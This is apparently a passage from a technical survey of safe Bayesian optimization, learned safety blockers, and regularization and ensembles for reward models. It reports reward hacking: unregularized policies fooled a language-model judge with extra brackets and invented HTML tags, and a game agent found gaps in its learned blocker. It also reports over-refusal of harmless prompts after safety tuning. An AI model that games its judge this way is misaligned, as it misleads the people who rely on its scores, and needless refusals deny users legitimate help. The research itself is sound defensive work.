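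3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could have the best score and those that could enlarge the set if they scored well.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose a walking robot has one dial, adjustable in steps of 0.1. The robot falls if its stability score is below 0, and only setting 2.0 is known to be safe. Let $L=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, with the same bell-shaped kernel as in the obstacle example.

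The robot scores 1.0 at setting 2.0, which gives a lower bound of 0.79 there. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit, so SafeOpt approves every setting from 1.3 to 2.7. The two ends of this range are the most uncertain, so SafeOpt tests one of them, 2.7. The robot scores 1.2 there, which raises the lower bound at that setting to 0.99 and extends the safe set up to 3.6.

Nobody has tested the input 2.5, but the first measurement put its score between -0.08 and 1.83, and the second narrowed this to between 0.97 and 1.40.

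SafeOpt cannot jump over a gap of unsafe settings, so it may never find the best setting overall. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, it tests only safe settings and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. The proof requires correct values of $L$ and $\beta$.

SafeOpt was also tested on recorded data. In one test, it recommended films to people whose ratings were already on file, and a film counted as unsafe if the viewer had rated it below the average of all ratings. For a viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, while an ordinary method without the safety rule made an unsafe choice on its fourth. In a second test, on muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while the ordinary method soon chose unsafe ones.

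### The number that users cannot know

If the robot's score dropped from 1.2 at setting 2.7 to -0.5 at 3.4, its slope would be about 2.4 in magnitude, and SafeOpt, relying on $L=1$, would have approved a setting that makes the robot fall.

The width $\beta$ is even harder to choose. A valid formula, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) give in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, is

$$\beta=\|f\|_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\big(I+K/\lambda\big)\Big)}$$

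where $R$ limits the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The difficult term is $\|f\|_k$, the norm of the unknown score function. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $\sum_i\alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. Functions with large or abrupt changes need large bumps of opposite sign, which give them a high norm.

In the obstacle example, a function that fits only the false alarm at 3 m has a norm of 1. Fitting the correct zero at 4 m as well raises the norm to 1.26. Further exact measurements cannot lower this figure, and the true function's norm may be higher. The data therefore provide only a lower limit on the norm, while SafeOpt needs an upper limit.

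In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that would let an engineer derive an upper limit on it from realistic knowledge of a machine. They conclude that SafeOpt cannot currently guarantee safety in practice as long as it depends on such a limit.

Most users simply set $\beta$ to 2 or 3. To test this habit, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. Methods that used the formula for $\beta$ had an allowed failure rate of 1%. In the table, a final performance of 100% means the method found the highest possible score, and 0% means it did no better than the safety threshold. LoSBO is the alternative they propose.

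| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

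With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average failure rate was below 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and for the worst function the rate was 13 times the limit. A user has only one machine, which could be the worst case. Assuming a very high norm does not solve the problem, because SafeOpt then often approves nothing beyond its starting point.

The kernel can also be too wide, which makes similar scores at distant settings too likely under the model. Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too wide and reported unsafe trials in 12.57% of runs. They also reported a rate of 9.43% for the worst function. The worst rate cannot be lower than the average, so one of the figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%.

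*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier application in which wrong kernel settings caused safety violations. It still describes a fixed $\beta$ as useful for cautious tuning, provided that users don't mistake it for a guarantee.

### Safety from a slope limit alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After measuring a score $y$ at setting $x$, it approves every setting $x'$ for which

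$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ on the way to $x'$, so the score at $x'$ must be at least $h$. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this is certain. In the dial example with $E=0.2$, the first score of 1.0 would approve every setting from 1.2 to 2.8.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which approved setting to test next. A badly chosen kernel can waste trials but cannot lead LoSBO to approve an unsafe setting, so Fiedler and colleagues could use $\beta=2$ without risking safety.

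The zero failure rate in the table was guaranteed because the researchers set $L$ by calculating each function's steepest slope from the function itself and adding 10%. Someone tuning a real machine could not calculate the slope this way. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation, and they warn against estimating it from trials, since those trials would have to be safe before $L$ was known. Their experiments are better evidence that LoSBO explores well than that users can find a correct $L$.

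Using one value of $L$ for the whole range can also be wasteful. If the score is steep in just one place, LoSBO has to take small steps everywhere. If $L$ doubles, LoSBO can approve new settings only half as far from each measurement.

### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep the norm and try to estimate it during tuning.

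After each trial, their system generates 1,000 random functions that match the measurements so far to within noise, and calculates the norm of each. It then picks a value near the top; with their settings, it can ignore roughly the highest 8%. A neural network also predicts the norm, and the system uses this prediction as a minimum. Later data can raise the estimate but never lower it.

The estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions (1%), although the theory allowed about 10%. But the researchers built the test functions much like the random ones, from kernel bumps with random positions and heights. A real machine's score function might look quite different.

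On one function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when it assumed a norm of 1 and was too cautious to find the best setting when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best setting. It also improved the controllers of six simulated systems without a violation, and tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials using only safe settings.

Part of the improvement came from estimating a separate norm for each small region around the tested settings. To explain why this helps, Tokmak and colleagues use the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by $a$ at every step. At $a=0.9999$ the system slowly approaches the target, and at $a=1.0001$ it moves away exponentially. The score can be smooth in the safe region and collapse just outside it, so a single norm for the whole range would be needlessly high for the safe region. But the collapse may be hard to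 predict from measurements taken in the safe region.

The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), an earlier version, assumed that the average norm of the generated functions was at least as high as the true norm. In both cases the user has to trust a way of generating functions instead of guessing a number. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. With the settings in their experiments, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 89% ($0.9\times0.99$), compared with 99% for SafeOpt with a correct norm.

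Researchers from both sides of this dispute have since worked together on *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). They measure a function on finer and finer grids, track how the norm of the fitted curve grows, and extrapolate to its final value. For one sine function, their two estimates were 4.49859 and 4.49873, and the true norm was 4.49880. They state that the higher estimate was never below the true norm in their tests, but here it was below by 0.00007.

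Their method needs exact measurements on a dense grid where every point is safe to test. This suits a controller that engineers can run freely on a computer. SafeOpt is meant for noisy measurements and grids where most points may be unsafe to test, so the new method does not yet supply the number SafeOpt needs.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, use neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. They generate random functions that fit the data and use the highest and lowest values at each setting as bounds. The functions can include sudden jumps, which ordinary kernels represent poorly. The method tuned a real pendulum without a violation, but it too needs an assumption, which is that the true function comes from the same distribution as the generated ones.

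### Learning what is dangerous from a few examples

Neural networks also generalize from a few safety examples, usually without a stated limit on how wrong they might be. In an early demonstration, *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person spend about four hours watching a system learn to play Atari games and blocking disastrous actions. A second network, the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. Where disasters were easy to recognize, the blocker prevented all of them. In a game with more complex disasters, it reduced their number, but the playing system found situations where the blocker failed.

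Language models can learn to refuse from a small share of their training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a few hundred safety demonstrations (3% of the fine-tuning examples) made a LLaMA model substantially safer without making it significantly less helpful on standard tests. With too many demonstrations, models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

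More recently, the refusal training in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* had both effects, although refusals made up less than 5% of its data.

The test for a helpful update explains both results. Before refusal training, a model is too likely to answer harmful prompts, so an update that makes refusal more likely reduces its error on other harmful prompts. The same update increases its error on harmless look-alikes, which the model was right to answer. The similar gradients that Chen and colleagues measured help explain why a few hundred examples can be enough.

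A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about weapons, fraud and poisons, so a few hundred examples probably don't teach it what harm is. They may mainly teach it to refuse when it recognizes these subjects. A robot's safety critic that starts from random parameters lacks that knowledge, so these results are weak evidence that it could learn from equally few accidents.

### Conditions for helpful spread

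Spread is most useful where danger changes little over the distance an update reaches. A label that affects the signal 30 cm away is harmless two metres from a cliff edge but can cause errors 20 cm from it. Developers can check whether spread helps by setting aside labelled examples from both sides of a known boundary, making an update, and measuring the change in error on each example. They should weight the results by how often each input occurs and how much harm a mistake there would do, because an unweighted average could hide a few serious missed dangers among many small improvements.

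The label also has to be correct. If it is wrong, the update moves the output the wrong way at every neighbour that was already right, and the more neighbours the update reaches, the more correct examples the network needs to undo the error.

It also helps if the system gets feedback before it relies heavily on a guess. SafeOpt tests a setting near the edge of its safe set, and the result determines how much further it can explore. But when a classifier blocks a harmless request, the error may never be detected, because nobody sees what would have happened if the request had gone through.

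Finally, spread is safer when nothing searches for the signal's mistakes. SafeOpt looks for high scores only among settings it has already approved. The game-playing system in *Trial without Error* could try any action the blocker let through.

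## Regularization: making the signal or its user less sensitive to local errors

When a policy searches for high scores, it tends to find the signal's mistakes. Regularization adds a penalty to the training of either the signal or the policy. The penalty makes such mistakes smaller or makes the policy less likely to settle on them.

### Smoothing out an isolated label

The most common penalty is weight decay, which adds the sum of the squared parameters, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss. The network then fits a label closely only if doing so reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the network has fitted every label.

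Kernel ridge regression shows what this does to spread. It picks the function $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\|f\|_k^2$$

where $\|f\|_k$ is the norm from the discussion of SafeOpt, which is high for functions with abrupt changes. If a network's gradients stayed fixed and its outputs started at zero, weight decay toward its starting parameters would give exactly this result, with the tangent kernel as $k$. The solution has the same form as SafeOpt's estimate $\mu(x)$, but here $\lambda$ is a penalty strength that the developer chooses.

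Two versions of the obstacle example use the same kernel as before and have labels at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m. In the first, every distance is safe and the label of 1 at 3 m is a mistake. In the second, 1 m and 2 m are dangerous and every label is correct.

| Distance | Wrong label at 3 m: label | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ | Real danger up to 2 m: label | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
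| 1 m | 0 | -0.05 | -0.01 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 2 m | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 3 m | 1 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 m | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0 | -0.04 | -0.02 |
| 5 m | 0 | -0.05 | -0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Suppose the robot avoids any distance with an output above 0.5. The weaker penalty leaves the false alarm, while the stronger one removes it and still flags the real danger. But the stronger penalty also cuts the drop in output between 2 m and 3 m from 0.80 to 0.40. At $\lambda=2$, the outputs at 1 m and 2 m fall to 0.44 and 0.42, so the robot no longer avoids the danger.

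The method also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a narrow hazard. If there really were an open hatch at 3 m, the labels would be the same as in the false-alarm version, and the stronger penalty would remove a correct warning. This matters for safety critics because their training data may contain only one example of a real danger.

Ridge regression and early stopping both keep more of what neighbouring labels have in common than of their differences, which suppresses isolated mistakes and blurs boundaries. For example, any pair of labels at 3 m and 4 m is the sum of a part that is equal at both points and a part that has the same size but opposite signs. With this kernel, the equal part has strength $\kappa=1.61$ and the opposite part $\kappa=0.39$. Ridge regression keeps a fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ of each part, which is 62% and 28% when $\lambda=1$. Stopping gradient descent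 after time $t$ (the step size times the number of steps) keeps $1-e^{-\kappa t}$, which is 80% and 33% when $t=1$.

Early stopping may work differently for a bootstrapped critic. In the lookup table that Lyle and colleagues analysed, bootstrapping corrected jagged errors first and broad, smooth ones last, so stopping early would leave the broad errors in place.

### A penalty on the average score

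Researchers have measured a similar trade-off in reward models. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add the squared average score of each training batch to the usual preference loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)^2$$

where $B$ is the number of comparisons in the batch. They argue that ordinary training makes the reward model overconfident by inflating its hidden vectors, and that the penalty restrains extreme scores. The formula only partly supports this. Scores of 10 and -10 average to zero and incur no penalty, so it does not limit the gap between two responses. It does discourage the overall level of the scores from drifting between prompts, which the preference loss ignores.

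They tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs of varying difficulty. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.9% to 55.7%, but reduced accuracy on easy pairs from 87.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because a policy in training often chooses between similar responses. With $\lambda=0.001$, a small language model trained on the penalized scores wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, and its win rate rose slightly, from 8.41% to 9.02%. The ordinary reward model was another team's published version, so differences in training may explain part of both results.

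### Equal scores for different wordings

Weight decay smooths the signal in every direction, but a developer may want smoothness only between inputs with the same meaning. Wu and colleagues, who found with reWordBench that rewording can reverse a reward model's preference, trained a model with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

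Here $s$ is the human score for response $y$, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$, and $\alpha$ was 10. The human scores came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases. For comparison, another model was trained with the same paraphrases added as ordinary examples, each with the original response's score.

Both objectives have the same perfect solution, a score of $s$ for both wordings, but they penalize errors differently. If both scores are too high by $e$, the extra-examples loss is $2e^2$ and the paraphrase-penalty loss is $e^2$. If one is too high by $e$ and the other too low by $e$, the extra-examples loss is still $2e^2$, but the paraphrase-penalty loss is $41e^2$. The paraphrase penalty therefore favors shared errors over disagreements. By design, it increases spillover between wordings, so a wrong human score will also affect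 the paraphrase.

The last column of the table covers only changes that the model never trained on, such as typing errors and renamed variables, and so excludes paraphrasing. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the paraphrase penalty.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy after all changes | Points lost to changes other than paraphrasing |
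|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The penalty also improved robustness to unfamiliar changes, and by more than the extra examples did. The extra examples reduced the losses in the last column only to 12.7, 13.3, 7.4 and 19.3 points. Surprisingly, the penalty did not always help with paraphrasing itself. The loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points on difficult chat prompts, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points on reasoning prompts.

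On safety prompts, the penalized model was more consistent but less accurate, even after the changes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in the training data, but the data also lacked explicit coding and arithmetic examples, and reasoning accuracy after the changes still improved. This suggests that a safety signal can become less accurate even as it becomes more consistent.

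The penalized model was also better at choosing responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied such picks as training data, the penalized model's results won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so the penalized model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. Using paraphrases is also risky because if one drops a warning from an answer about mixing chemicals, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore the omission.

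### Preserving what the language model has learned

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The developer replaces the final layer, which predicts words, with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random parameters, and training the model through this layer can distort the internal representation that the language model learned from its much larger training data.

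Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the word-predicting layer alongside the new one and train both:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}},\qquad L_{\text{text}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi(y_w\mid x)$ is the probability that the word-predicting layer gives to the preferred response. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 0.1. Because both layers use the same hidden states, the representation has to remain useful for writing text while it adapts to scoring. This should keep the tangent kernel closer to the similarities that the language model already recognized, though they did not measure the kernel.

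The model tested is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench come from other sources than the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with ordinary training and then with the text penalty.

| Training comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
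| 8,000 | 66.1 → 69.0 | 65.1 → 71.9 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| 40,000 | 68.8 → 71.5 | 70.3 → 78.7 | 69.1 → 73.0 |
| 400,000 | 72.1 → 73.2 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 71.2 → 73.4 |

On both unfamiliar tests, the penalized model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary one trained on 400,000. The benefit for safety depended more on the amount of data. For a larger Mistral model, the penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts from 74.7% to 83.6% with 40,000 comparisons, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.8% with 400,000.

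Some evidence supports the idea that the random layer does harm. Yang and colleagues compared freezing a model's representation with ordinary training. With 8,000 comparisons, the frozen model scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, against 65.1% for ordinary training, and the two were level on MT-Bench. With 400,000 comparisons, freezing was clearly worse on all three tests, because the model needed to adapt its representation to the preferences.

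The penalty also reduced overoptimization. The responses picked by the penalized Mistral model, from up to 405 candidates, reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels at random. The penalized model still reached a gold score above 1.0 with no significant decline, while most of the others overoptimized more severely than before. Random swaps are easier to average out than the patterned mistakes that Pan and colleagues studied, so the second experiment is weaker evidence about human errors.

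The paper also compares its method with label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, and finds no consistent benefit from label smoothing. But its printed formula for label smoothing reduces to 0.8 times the ordinary loss. Unless that is a misprint, the comparison provides little evidence about label smoothing.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the method's score swung between about 45 and 65 as the penalty weight changed, and always stayed below an ordinary reward model's. The paper suggests that predicting text conflicts with learning preferences. It was promoting a rival method, which it tested with weights as high as 10. If the same range was used here, many of the weights were far above 0.1, which Yang and colleagues had already found too strong. That could explain the swings, but not why no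 weight matched an ordinary reward model.

Two of the seven score-based models that lost accuracy on reWordBench also used this method. They may have lost more accuracy without it, but preserving the language model's representation did not make them robust to rewording.

Another approach ties the score more closely to the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues train a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from an answer, and use the decoder's error to regularize the reward model. They aim to reduce the influence of misleading cues such as length and an overly agreeable tone.

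### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how the policy uses it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that overrated responses often sit on sharp peaks of the learned score, where a small change makes the score drop. Their method trains the policy parameters $\phi$ to maximize

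$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average learned score of the policy's responses and $\gamma$ is the penalty strength. Penalizing a steep gradient is a known way to steer training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower $J$.

The next part of the argument connects flat regions of the parameters to flat regions of the actions. It assumes a policy that outputs a mean action plus random Gaussian noise $Z$, and a learned score whose slope changes by at most $b$ per unit of distance. If shifting the mean action by up to $D$ lowers the average score by at most $\hat L$, the slope of the learned score at the mean action is at most

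$$G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{b}{2}D+b\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

If the score's slope is small enough near the policy's mean action, two nearby actions can have very different scores only if at least one is far from that mean, and the policy rarely takes such actions.

Finally, the argument connects steep scores to wrong scores. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two actions within $\delta$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their learned scores differ by more than some larger number $K$, the reward model must be wrong about the difference. When such pairs make up a share $P$ of all pairs of the policy's actions, the reward model's preference loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

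$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With $K=2$ and $L\delta=0.5$, this minimum is 0.013 if 10% of pairs are too steep and 0.0013 if 1% are.

But a lower minimum does not guarantee a lower loss. The policy could reach a broad region where the reward model overrates everything by the same amount, and no pair there would be too steep. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even favour such regions, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. The assumptions also fit robots better than chatbots, since text has no Gaussian noise and no obvious distance between answers. For text, Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the language model's hidden space.

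#### Flatness and accuracy

To test the connection, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold model's preferences. They kept the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model but periodically replaced that model with the current policy. After each reset, the gradient spiked and then shrank. As it shrank, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss also fell. These simultaneous declines do not establish a cause, because many things change as a policy settles down.

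A second experiment is more convincing because it varied the penalty directly. Stronger gradient regularization led to a lower reward-model loss on 4,096 pairs of the policy's responses, and with a strong penalty the loss fell below its starting value. Some of this drop could be because the pairs were easier to rank, which also lowers the loss. Comparing the reward model's loss with the gold model's on the same pairs would separate the two effects.

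#### Gains in training

The main comparison trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred their responses to reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
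| Same penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1-Nano also labelled the reward model's training data, so the comparison cannot detect mistakes in GPT-4.1-Nano's own preferences. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with other reward models, gradient regularization clearly outperformed resets with the weaker ones, while resets did slightly better with the strongest. This is the expected pattern if gradient regularization helps by avoiding the reward model's errors, since weaker reward models make more of them.

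The largest gains came on school maths problems, with a small language model as the judge. Without regularization, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In these experiments, the unregularized policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which is the kind of narrow error the argument is about. Neither penalty was tuned for these problems, so the usual one might have done better at a different strength.

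Gradient regularization computes a second gradient after a tiny step along the first. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

### What each method can fix and what it can break

| Method | Error it reduces | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and early stopping | Isolated wrong labels | Missed narrow dangers and blurred boundaries |
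| Average-score penalty (Hong and colleagues) | Wrong rankings of similar responses | Wrong rankings of easy pairs |
| Paraphrase penalty (Wu and colleagues) | Different scores for the same meaning | One wrong score shared by every wording |
| Hidden-state regularization (Yang and colleagues) | Mistakes on unfamiliar inputs when data are scarce | Poorly learned preferences if the penalty is too strong |
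| Gradient regularization (Ackermann and colleagues) | Policies that exploit sharp peaks in the score | Policies that settle in broad overrated regions |

Some of these methods could work against each other. Weight decay turns a sharp false peak into a lower, broader one. The lower peak attracts the policy less, but gradient regularization is also less likely to steer the policy away from it. Spillover has a similar effect, since an error that has spread widely no longer forms a sharp peak. Researchers could test this by planting wrong labels in a reward model's training data, varying the weight decay, and measuring how often policies trained with and without gradient regularization exploit the resulting errors.

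The experiments on reward models and gradient regularization all used language models, so the results may not carry over to safety critics. Ackermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a closely related method, sharpness-aware minimization, produced more robust policies for continuous control. Such a method could keep a robot out of a small region of states where its critic underestimates the cost. It would help little on the delivery robot's wet floor, where the critic underestimates the cost everywhere.

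## Ensembles and pessimism: what disagreement reveals and what it misses

A single network gives no indication that an estimate is a guess. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task with different random starting parameters or different data. Their outputs tend to match where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. A wide spread among the outputs means that some of them must be wrong, and a cautious system can respond with pessimism, assuming a higher penalty or a lower reward. But an error that all the members share produces no spread.

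### Ways to combine the members

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of several reward models into one:

$$\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Three ways to combine an ensemble's predictions are the mean, the worst case, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). For costs, a cautious estimate is a higher one, so the worst case is the maximum and the multiple of the variance is added.

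The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All members are right | 1.8 each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All members overrate it | 5 each | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean wrongly ranks the first response above the second, a mistake both cautious rules avoid. All three rules rank the third response highest.

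The variance penalty gives the first response a score of 0, although no member scored it below 1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this by treating the rules as cases of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can shift weight toward the low scores but incurs a penalty set by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large, the result is the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the exact formula gives the first response 1.22. The variance rule gives 0 because it assumes a symmetric distribution, in which one very high score implies that very low values are possible too.

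Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because these contain too little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their work is theoretical, and it clarifies each rule's assumptions more than it shows which rule works best. The third response scores 5 at every value of $\beta$.

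### What five members are worth

Suppose each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\Big[J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\,r\,\sigma^2\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

The effective number $J_{\text{eff}}$ is how many independent members would give an equally accurate average. For five members with a correlation of 0.6, it is $5/3.4$, or about 1.5. For a hundred, it is 1.66, and it can't exceed $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ however many are added. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 would help more than adding members, since five members would then have a $J_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.3.

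Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, relate this to disagreement. If the members have no constant differences in their scores, the expected variance among them is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r)$$

The expected disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to each member's error variance, $\sigma^2$. With five members whose errors are independent, 80% of the error variance appears as disagreement and 20% remains in the average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, only 32% appears as disagreement and 68% remains. So if two ensembles of the same size have equally accurate members, the one with less disagreement has the less accurate average.

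### How spillover makes members agree

In the obstacle example, a wrong label of 1 at 3 m raised a cost model's output to 0.50 there and to 0.30 at 4 m. If five cost models have the same kernel and train on the same label, all five give these outputs and don't disagree anywhere. If their kernels instead range from half the original width to twice it, their outputs at 4 m range from 0.07 to 0.44, but all five still give 0.50 at 3 m. Disagreement between the models therefore reveals some of the error's spread, but not the wrong label that caused it.

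Reward models that start from the same pretrained language model have similar internal representations, so their kernels are probably similar too. Researchers usually create an ensemble by changing only the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

Training each ensemble member on a separate part of the data would put each wrong label into only one member. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) do this with language models trained directly on preferences in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They correct the probabilities from each member, take the lowest corrected probability for each response, and rescale the results to sum to 1. A response that only one member has learned to overrate therefore gains little. They report that the method improves on ordinary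 direct preference optimization for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

Splitting the data has limits, though. If raters generally prefer long answers, every part of the data will reflect that preference. The members are also small add-ons to the same base model. Splitting leaves each member with less data to learn from, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset.

A single reward model can also provide a cautious score. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate a confidence interval for each response's reward and choose the response with the highest lower limit. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, which in practice come from a pretrained model. The interval reflects uncertainty about the weights, so it can be narrow and wrong if the features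 fail to separate a true answer from a plausible false one.

### Early tests with reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different seeds on the same 46,000 prompts, using labels from a much larger gold model. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels. When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance between the scores did not.

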